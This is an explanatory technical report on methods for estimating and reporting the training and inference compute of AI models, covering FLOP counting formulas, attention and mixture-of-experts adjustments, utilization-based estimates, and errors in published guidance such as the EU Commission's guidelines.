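# Methods for estimating and reporting training and inference compute

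## What a compute figure measures

AI compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to train or run an AI model. Researchers, companies and lawmakers quote it as a single number, such as 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and use it to estimate a model's capability and cost and to decide which rules apply. No chip displays the total, so someone has to decide which work to include and then calculate it, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

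The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts speed into an amount for a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor. The chip's top speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Older work often uses the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for one day, or a little under 10²⁰ FLOP.

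### One layer, counted by hand

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called parameters, and training sets their values. Most parameters are weights. In a layer with three inputs and two outputs, each output has one weight for each input, plus one extra constant called the bias.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the weights for the top output are 0.5, −1 and 2, with a bias of 1. The computer multiplies 1 by 0.5, 2 by −1 and 3 by 2, and adds each product to a running total, which ends at 4.5. It adds the bias to reach 5.5. Then it applies a fixed function, such as one that turns negative results into zero, which leaves 5.5 unchanged. This takes three multiplications, three additions for the running total, one addition for the bias and one operation for the function, for a total of 8 FLOP. The other output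 takes the same number, so the layer has 8 parameters and requires 16 FLOP.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, gives the general rule that a layer with N inputs and M outputs requires 2NM + M + M operations. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 2NM is about 8.4 million and the other two terms add only 8,192, or 0.1%, so practitioners drop them, which leaves two FLOP per weight. The factor of two is a convention. Chips usually do the multiplication and the addition in one instruction, a fused multiply-add, and some counting software records that as one operation, so two correct counts of the same layer can differ by a factor of two.

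So far this is a forward pass, which computes the layer's output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. In the small layer, the computer multiplies each output's error by each input to get the correction for every weight, which takes six multiply-adds. It then multiplies each output's error by each weight, six more, to work out the error for the layer before. The forward pass needed six. A backward pass therefore costs about twice a forward pass, and training on a piece of data costs about three times as much as running the model on it. (The very first layer has no layer before it and skips half of the backward work.)

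A language model performs floating-point operations (FLOP) for every token it takes in or produces. A token is roughly a word or part of a word. As a rule of thumb, each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter in a forward pass and 6 in training. Active parameters are the ones that process a given token, and some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training is all later training of the same weights, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides how the weights change. Inference is using the trained model to produce output, which requires only forward passes.

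### Four correct figures for one model

A hypothetical developer releases one model in a year, with 100 billion active parameters. It pre-trains the model on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Post-training adds another 10²⁵ FLOP. Before and during this work, the developer also runs experiments, abandons some training runs and trains models it never releases, so the released model accounts for one-eighth of its research and training compute. Customers then run a quadrillion tokens through the model before the developer retires it.

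| Boundary | What it includes | FLOP | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | The long opening run | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| All training of the released weights | Adds post-training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |
| R&D compute | Adds experiments, failed runs and unreleased models | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 11 |
| Lifetime use | Adds 2 × 10²⁶ of inference | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 17 |

Every figure in the table is correct, but comparing this developer's R&D total with a rival's pre-training total would make the developer appear to have a tenfold lead that may not exist.

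The invented numbers have some basis in published estimates. For the R&D line, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that training released models made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. These are shares of spending, and the gap in FLOP is probably narrower because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big planned run does. For the inference line, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. That is close to the invented ratio, but it covers a whole company over one year, not one model over its life.

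Of the components a compute figure may include, post-training has changed the most. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning typically used about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. At that scale, including it in a figure made little difference. A later essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff reports that the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. It also reports that compute for such training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months.

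Published compute figures do not always specify what they include. In December 2026, a forum user, backslashN (2026), relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Only a separate clarification on social media made clear that this included post-training. Epoch AI describes its own figures in two ways. *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the essay with Google DeepMind describes Epoch AI's training figure as the sum of pre-training and post-training.

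### Why people want the number

Scaling laws are the scientific reason for measuring compute. Researchers trained models of many sizes and found that as training compute rises, a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, falls along a fairly smooth curve. This helps developers plan, since they can estimate a run's total compute before paying for it.

A compute figure helps outsiders separate two causes of progress. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) attributes improvements in models both to companies using more compute and to researchers learning to get more out of the same chips. If compute accounts for most of the progress, then chip factories, data centres and power grids limit how fast AI can advance. If know-how does, there is much less to slow it down. Nobody can tell which cause matters more without knowing how much compute went into each model.

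A compute figure can also be converted into estimates of cost and energy. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic. The EU's AI Act also uses compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators partly because a developer can calculate it before releasing a model, and a cloud company can check the figure against chip use without seeing the model or its data.

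### How good a guide to capability?

In a 2024 review of compute trends, Epoch AI credited about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to greater scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. Heim and Koessler are more cautious about using compute as a proxy. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is loose. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually, and on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, though in some cases further scaling reversed this.

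The bigger difficulty is that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and much recent progress came from elsewhere. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained further to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and they judge that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the claim that o1 was built from GPT-4o is an informed guess, and because o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so training does not explain the whole gain. R1-Zero is a cleaner case because its scores come from the start and end of one training process, during which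 it went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

Some capability gains don't show up in a model's training compute. A model performs better with a web browser and a place to run code, but its training compute stays the same. When a small model is trained to imitate a large one, some of its ability comes from compute that is counted in the large model's total.

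A FLOP total also doesn't measure the quality of the training methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a reply under backslashN's post. Those models are newer than Grok 4, so part of the difference comes from a year of better training methods.

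Compute thus seems much better for sorting models into broad classes than for ranking models with similar compute. A thousandfold gap in training compute is strong evidence about which model can do more, but the example of Grok 4 suggests that a fivefold gap is weak evidence. Epoch AI and its co-writers defend roughly this use of compute figures. They expect the most capable models to keep coming from the top of the spending range, so compute figures could be used to choose which models to examine more closely, and those models could then be tested directly.

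### From 15 data points to 3,500 models

Systematic counting began in 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute behind some 15 well-known results, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. They found a 300,000-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.4 months, between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Later estimates have replaced that rate. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gathered more than 120 models and found a doubling time closer to six months. By 2024 Epoch AI had tripled its number of estimates and put growth at four to five times a year. It left AlphaGo Zero and a related Go program, AlphaGo Master, out of its preferred estimate for the largest models, because most of their compute went into simulated games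 and the two together skewed the overall trend. Its database now lists over 3,500 models, going back to 1950.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026. More chips per run, longer runs and better chips all contribute to this growth. Longer runs may soon stop contributing, since Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is not worthwhile and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027.

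Compute can grow faster within a single family of models than at the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites *New York Times* figures for OpenAI's GPT series that rise from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, or about ninefold a year. Much of the difference arises because early language models were small and caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds only around 2020.

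The fivefold-a-year trend is least certain for recent models. Ritchie points out that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has an estimate. If the growth rate were calculated from only the first and last models in a six-year period, a tenfold error in the last estimate would make a true rate of fivefold a year look like 3.4-fold or 7.3-fold. Epoch AI fits its line through many models, which reduces the effect of such errors, and gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. That interval cannot account for models whose compute nobody outside the companies has managed to estimate.

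## Counting operations from the model's design and its tokens

The formula C = 6ND estimates a language model's training compute, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of training tokens. Each operation counts once, whatever number format the chip uses. Epoch AI prefers this method for its database when a developer has published enough detail, because estimating from chips and hours usually requires a guess about how much of the chips' peak performance the training run used.

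### Where the six comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes the list through L layers. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In the standard shape, attention has four d × d grids of weights. The feed-forward block widens the list to 4d numbers and narrows it again, which takes 4d² weights each way. That makes 12d² weights per layer, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of the whole model as N = 12Ld².

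As in the small layer counted by hand earlier, each weight requires 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, of which 2 compute its gradient and 2 pass the error back. A model with N weights therefore uses 6N FLOP per training token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

Updating the weights also takes arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a batch size of about 50 million tokens for the pre-training of the company's language model Beam. At roughly a dozen FLOP per weight, the updates came to about a millionth of the total compute. With very small batches, the update takes about as much compute as another forward pass, and Epoch AI puts the backward pass at three times the forward pass instead of twice.

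Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. A frozen weight takes 4 FLOP per token, because the computer still uses it in the forward pass and to pass the error back, but doesn't work out a correction for it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the total as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. Here "active" has to mean "trainable", which is not its usual meaning. With 1 billion trainable weights out of 10 billion, training takes 42 billion FLOP per token, against 60 billion for training everything. The formula overcounts frozen layers that come before every trainable one. They need only 2 FLOP per weight per token, because the error doesn't have to pass back through them.

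### The attention term

The formula leaves out part of attention. For each token, the computer compares a list called the query with a list called the key from every token in the text. It then adds up a third list from each token, the value, weighted by how well that token's key matched the query. These steps multiply data by data, so a count of weights doesn't include them. For each token in a text of T tokens, the comparisons take 2Td FLOP and the adding up takes another 2Td. Over L layers, that makes 4LTd per token in the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as much, which brings the total to 12LTd per token.

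In a standard transformer, 6N is 72Ld², so dividing 12LTd by 6N gives T/(6d). Most language models predict the next token and use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Each token therefore attends to half the text on average, and the ratio falls to T/(12d). *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-writing model, derives the attention term with this halving. The table shows how much attention adds to 6ND with the halving included.

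| Length of training texts (tokens) | Model 4,096 wide | Model 16,384 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4% | 1% |
| 8,192 | 17% | 4% |
| 32,768 | 67% | 17% |
| 131,072 | 267% | 67% |

If the acceptable error is 5%, the term that the short formula omits matters once T exceeds 0.6d, which is about 2,500 tokens for the narrower model and 9,800 for the wider one. At T = 12d, that term is as large as everything the short formula counts.

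T is the sequence length used in training, which can be much shorter than the longest input the finished model accepts. Beam accepts a million tokens, but Reflection pre-trained it on sequences of 16,384.

Published counts differ on whether to halve the attention term. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the full 12LTd, following the formula Google used for its PaLM model. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does the same for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, trained on 8,192-token texts. The weights account for 45.0 billion FLOP per token, and attention adds 12.9 billion, or 29%. With the halving, attention would add 14%. The halved figure is the better measure of the arithmetic a masked model needs, although a simple program computes every comparison and then discards half. The full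 term is right for models without a causal mask. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) uses it for diffusion language models, which fill in gaps anywhere in a text and can look in both directions.

### A slip in the Commission's footnote

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, give 6ND as an approximation for large transformers that use all their weights for every token. A footnote defines "large" as having significantly more than T/12 parameters. This test appears to come from Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite for the formula, but Kaplan and colleagues compare T/12 with the model's width, not its number of parameters.

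The Commission's substitution makes the test nearly meaningless, because no language model of practical size could fail it. A standard transformer with 35 layers and a width of 1,536 has about a billion parameters. On texts of 131,072 tokens, T/12 is about 10,900. The parameter count is about 90,000 times larger, so the model passes easily, yet attention would require seven times as many operations as 6ND.

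The original condition is also a little loose. Kaplan and colleagues call the attention term relatively small whenever the width exceeds T/12, but the two terms are equal at that width. Dropping the attention term caused little error in their work because their texts were mostly 1,024 tokens long. At that length, for a model 1,600 wide, one of the shapes they discuss, the attention term is 5% of the other term.

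A developer who relied on the footnote could break another part of the European Commission's guidelines, which asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. For a standard transformer with a width of 4,096, the error in 6ND exceeds 30% once the training texts are longer than about 14,700 tokens, regardless of the number of layers.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and report a gap of about 6%. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

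The attention formula accounts for the gap. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds 4.2% to the count for the shorter texts and 67% for the long ones. With 5% of the tokens in long texts, attention adds 7.3% on average, which raises the total to 4.07 × 10²⁵. Nearly half of that increase comes from the long texts. Without the causal halving, the total would be about 4.3 × 10²⁵, so the detailed count must have included the halving.

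Because the gap is small, Erben and colleagues recommend using 6ND for each phase of training in most cases. They recommend more detailed formulas when training mainly uses texts longer than 100,000 tokens, or when an estimate from chips and hours differs greatly from the 6ND estimate. The advice is sound for a model like this one. If Meta had used 131,000-token texts throughout, 6ND would have missed 40% of the operations.

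### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its feed-forward weights into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Beam has 256 experts in each of 49 layers and uses 8 per layer for each token. Reflection gives Beam's dimensions in enough detail to recalculate both published parameter counts.

| Part of Beam | All weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) |
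|---|---|---|
| Experts, 49 layers | 493.25 | 15.41 |
| Attention, 52 layers | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks, 3 layers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Routers | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Input and output word tables | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Total | 501.3 | 23.4 |

N in the formula has to be the 23.4 billion. With 23.8 trillion training tokens, pre-training comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Using all 501.3 billion weights would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 21 times too high and far above the threshold.

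The European Commission defines the parameter count in its formula as the total number of parameters and gives no version for mixture-of-experts models, so developers have to adapt it themselves. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, applies the formula with active parameters, the approach Erben and colleagues recommend.

Attention adds only a few percent to Beam's operation count because five in every six layers look back only 512 tokens. It would add more than 20% if every layer looked back over the full 16,384. An outsider who knows the published width and text length, but not how far back each layer looks, can therefore get the count wrong.

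### Adding up the layers

When a model departs from the standard design, it is safer to count the operations in each layer and add them up. Epoch AI provides a table for this, and its main rows simplify to the following.

| Layer | Weights | FLOP in a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | inputs × outputs | 2 × weights |
| Convolution | filter height × filter width × input channels × filters | 2 × weights × positions the filter visits |
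| LSTM, an older design for sequences | 4 × (inputs + outputs) × outputs | 2 × weights, per token |
| Attention, standard shape | 4d² | 8d² + 4Td, per token |
| Word table at the input | vocabulary × width | 0 |

The original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), is a good worked example. Its larger version has a width d of 1,024 and six pairs of layers, each with three attention blocks and two feed-forward blocks. Epoch AI assumes sentences of T = 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. An attention block then takes 8d² + 4Td, or 8.5 million FLOP per token, and a feed-forward block takes 16d², or 16.8 million. The six pairs take 354 million. The output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, adds 61 million, so a forward pass takes 415 million FLOP per token. The Google researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens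 in total. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI's own total for this example is lower, at 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because its calculation uses 64 instead of 1,024 as the length of the vectors that feed the attention blocks. Each block therefore comes out at 2.6 million FLOP instead of 8.5 million. The short formula is closer, since 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the original paper's 213 million parameters. Epoch AI checked its own parameter count against that figure but missed the error, because its count also included three separate word-embedding tables where the original model shares one, and the extra weights happened to offset the missing ones.

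### Reused weights, images and repeated data

The short formula works because a transformer uses each weight once per token. A convolution, the standard layer in older image models, slides small filters across an image and uses each weight once at every position. Epoch AI describes a layer with 16 filters, each 5 × 5 × 5, that move two pixels at a time over a 400 × 400 image. The layer has 2,000 weights and each filter visits 40,000 positions, so it uses 160 million FLOP per image, whereas counting two FLOP per weight would give only 4,000.

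The guide's table gives the correct formula, but its example puts the layer at about 10¹² FLOP, more than 6,000 times too high, and concludes that the convolution dominates the whole model. In fact the LSTM that follows uses 1.3 billion FLOP per image, about eight times as much as the convolution. The corrected total for the training run is about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with the guide's 7.9 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's database documentation has the same error in its general formula for convolutions, which multiplies by the image's area twice and leaves out the filter's area. That formula also gives about 10¹² FLOP for this layer.

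Models that take in images or sound need separate values of N and D for each component. A common image encoder cuts a 224 × 224 picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, giving 196 tokens per picture that a count of the training text leaves out. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training AI models, uses a different rule for each type of model. It applies 6ND to large models that process text and images together. For image-generating diffusion models, it adds up the operations in convolutions and attention over all the steps that remove noise from a picture. For image transformers, it sets training compute at six times the compute of one inference step. The usual multiple is three, so this rule overstates compute twofold unless the inference compute is counted in multiply-adds.

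D is the number of tokens a model processes, including repeats. For Beam, Reflection collected 13.7 trillion unique tokens and passed over them 1.73 times on average, for a total of 23.8 trillion. Using the dataset's size as D would understate Beam's pre-training compute by 42%. In a more extreme example from the European Commission, a model with 2.6 billion parameters passed over 61 billion tokens 164 times. That takes about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the 10²³ at which the Commission presumes that a model that generates language is general-purpose. Counting a single pass would give less than 10²¹. The formula also omits the forward passes a model uses to generate text during reinforcement learning, which must be counted separately.

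### What the count leaves out

Every practical count omits some arithmetic. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on language models that interpret heart recordings, leaves out normalization (rescaling each list of numbers to keep it within a steady range), position encoding, nonlinear functions and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. Each of these takes a few FLOP for each of the d numbers in a list, while the arithmetic with the weights takes 24d² FLOP per layer. At a width of 4,096, the omitted operations are around a hundredth of a percent of the count. The paper also leaves out the encoder that turns the heart recording into input for the language model. This suits its purpose of comparing how much compute the language model needs for different ways of presenting a recording, but its figures don't cover the whole system.

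Word tables make a bigger difference. The computer only looks up a row in the input table, which takes no arithmetic, but it multiplies by every weight in the equally large output table, which takes the usual two FLOP per weight. An exact count therefore includes the output table and omits the input table. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, that gives the 45.0 billion FLOP per token before attention. Counting both tables gives 48.2 billion, and counting neither gives 41.9 billion.

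Whether researchers count the word tables has affected their results. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables, while Google DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The two studies gave substantially different advice on how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the disagreement to three causes, one of which was the last layer's compute.

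The error is largest for small models, because their word tables take up a large share of their weights. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) lists a model with 302 million active parameters, of which the two tables hold 197 million. Multiplying 302 million by 6 overstates the compute per token, excluding attention, by nearly half. The paper warns against using active parameters to measure FLOP. For Beam, the same mistake adds only about 3%.

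Recomputed activations are the largest omission. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Recomputing everything once adds a forward pass, which raises the count by a third, from 6N to 8N. That is far beyond a 5% tolerance for omissions, but the argument for leaving it out is that recomputation doesn't change the trained model. If it were counted, two developers who trained identical models on identical data would report different figures because one had less memory. The European Commission lists recomputation among the things a developer need not count. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* follows the same convention, giving one figure of 57.9 billion FLOP per token for setups that recompute different amounts.

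### Letting software count

Profilers are programs that record what a model does as it runs, and some can count FLOP automatically. Epoch AI tried several in 2022 and found that they worked for the forward pass, but most gave wrong figures when the test included the backward pass. The tools did not cover some operations and left them out of the total without warning. A common workaround is to measure only the forward pass and scale up. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling laws, takes its forward-pass figures from a counter built into PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

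Software that reports FLOP may also be using the short formula. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tools for analysing the performance of AI hardware, reads recorded operation counts for Google's TPU chips. For runs recorded with PyTorch, however, it calculates FLOP from the model's active parameters, or from its total parameters if nobody has entered the active number. For a model like Beam, using the total would make the result about 21 times too high.

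## Estimating compute from chips, hours and utilization

The formula 6ND requires a model's active parameters and token count, and many developers publish neither. They may still disclose which chips they used and for how long. A second method starts from that information:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, not parameters. L is the training time in seconds, and H is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s for the number format used in training. U is utilization, the share of that peak that went into operations the model needs. Datasheets list H, and N and L are simple facts about the run. U is harder to determine because someone has to measure or guess it, and any percentage error in U causes the same percentage error in C.

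OpenAI's ImageGPT, a 2020 model that completes partial pictures, makes a simple example. OpenAI disclosed that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one day of work by one V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made by NVIDIA, so the figure already combines N and L. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilization:

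2,500 × 86,400 s × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI normally assumes 30% to 40% utilization. It chose the low end here because the V100 reaches its 16-bit peak only when a model's dimensions suit the chip's matrix circuits. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers trained their medical language model on one V100 for a week but didn't state the format, which Epoch AI says could change the estimate by a factor of four.

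### Runs that change size

Calculating compute separately for each period and adding the results accounts for changes in cluster size, chip type and utilization during training. Suppose a developer trains for 30 days on 10,000 A100s at 40% utilization, then for 20 days on 8,000 H100s at 35%. The two periods use 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 8.0 × 10²⁴. The H100s supply 35% of the chip-hours but 60% of the compute, so a chip-hour total that mixes chip types is a poor measure of compute.

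*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) includes a calculation of this kind for a language model from the Italian company Engineering Group. All the chips were A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

| Phase | GPU-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training (curated data) | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
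| Post-training | 4,000 | about 8% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

Applying 21% to every hour would give 6.0 × 10²², only 4% too high, because pre-training took 93% of the hours. The shortcut is riskier for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, since chips generating text run at low utilization.

The chip count can also be too high, because developers tend to quote the largest cluster they used. EngGPT2's pre-training ran for 23 days on up to 512 GPUs. If all of them had worked throughout, it would have used 283,000 GPU-hours, 20% more than the real figure. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B had 24,000 GPUs, but training used at most 16,000. Reflection trained Beam on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest as spares that ran less important jobs, so its 6,144 training GPUs sat in racks that held 6,912.

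### Three different percentages

The GPU utilization percentage shown by monitoring tools is the wrong number to put in the formula, because it measures the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip that spends the whole day waiting for memory mid-calculation can show 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) makes the same point about programs limited by memory speed, where this percentage can stay high while useful arithmetic drops.

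The right one starts from model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

Meta reported that its first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100. Each token needed about 406 billion FLOP, attention included, so each chip did 154 trillion useful FLOP/s out of a possible 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* therefore puts the MFU at 49%.

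MFU counts only the operations the model needs, so it excludes recomputed activations. If a developer recomputes all activations, chips that execute operations at 40% of their peak rate have an MFU of 30%.

The result also depends on how the developer counts attention operations. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use 2.65 trillion FLOP per token on texts of 8,192 tokens, about 5% more than a count that halves attention for the causal mask, so the same run would have an MFU about 5% higher by NVIDIA's count. Reflection leaves attention out of its count. This omission lowered Beam's MFU by about 2% in pre-training, but it probably explains part of the drop to 7.7% when Reflection trained on 512,000-token texts.

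MFU usually describes a run only while it is working, but the run's calendar time also includes periods when the cluster is stopped. If L is calendar time, U has to be the MFU multiplied by the share of that time that produced lasting progress.

### What keeps MFU low

Chips can calculate faster than they can fetch data because their processors have improved faster than their memory. A large model is also spread over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results over a slower network, and some operations have to wait for others to finish. Small software details affect speed too. Reflection found that one routine for rescaling numbers occupied so much of each chip that communication between chips stalled. Replacing it shortened every training step by 10%.

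*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training Llama 3.1 405B, gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, where each group of chips processed less data per step. MFU fell to 38% with sequences of 131,072 tokens.

| Pre-training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
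| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 A100 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% at full speed, 18% on average |

Epoch AI's documentation gives 30% to 50% as typical utilization for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. An Epoch AI analysis of growth in training compute found utilization rising by a factor of 1.1 a year, based on estimates for only 22 models. The two 2026 runs in the table had lower utilization, contrary to that trend. Much of the difference is probably because both models are mixtures of experts, which have to send each token to whichever chips hold its experts. Older chips can't explain EngGPT2's lower utilization, since it was trained on the same type of GPU as LLaMA 65B.

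A GPU's datasheet peak can also be misleading. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training models with consumer hardware, ran one large matrix multiplication on an L40S GPU and reached only about 270 trillion FLOP/s of its advertised 362 trillion. A cheaper card, the 5060 Ti, reached 108% of its advertised peak. These gaps don't make an estimate wrong as long as H is the same peak that the developer used to calculate U. Beam's percentages are based on a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 2,500 trillion for its own GPUs, and combining that peak with Beam's MFU would inflate the estimate by 11%. The FP4 paper also measures 4-bit training against a 16-bit peak, which can push MFU above 100%.

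### Failures and restarts

In ordinary large-scale training, all chips work in step, so one broken GPU stops the whole run. The developer then replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, 419 of them unplanned, yet the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that 95% to 97% of the time in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs was useful. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 useful minutes in every 18, or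 44%. Their method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which they calculate would raise useful time to 80%. An outsider who doesn't know which restart method a developer used could misestimate the compute of a run this size by almost a factor of two, even with the correct MFU.

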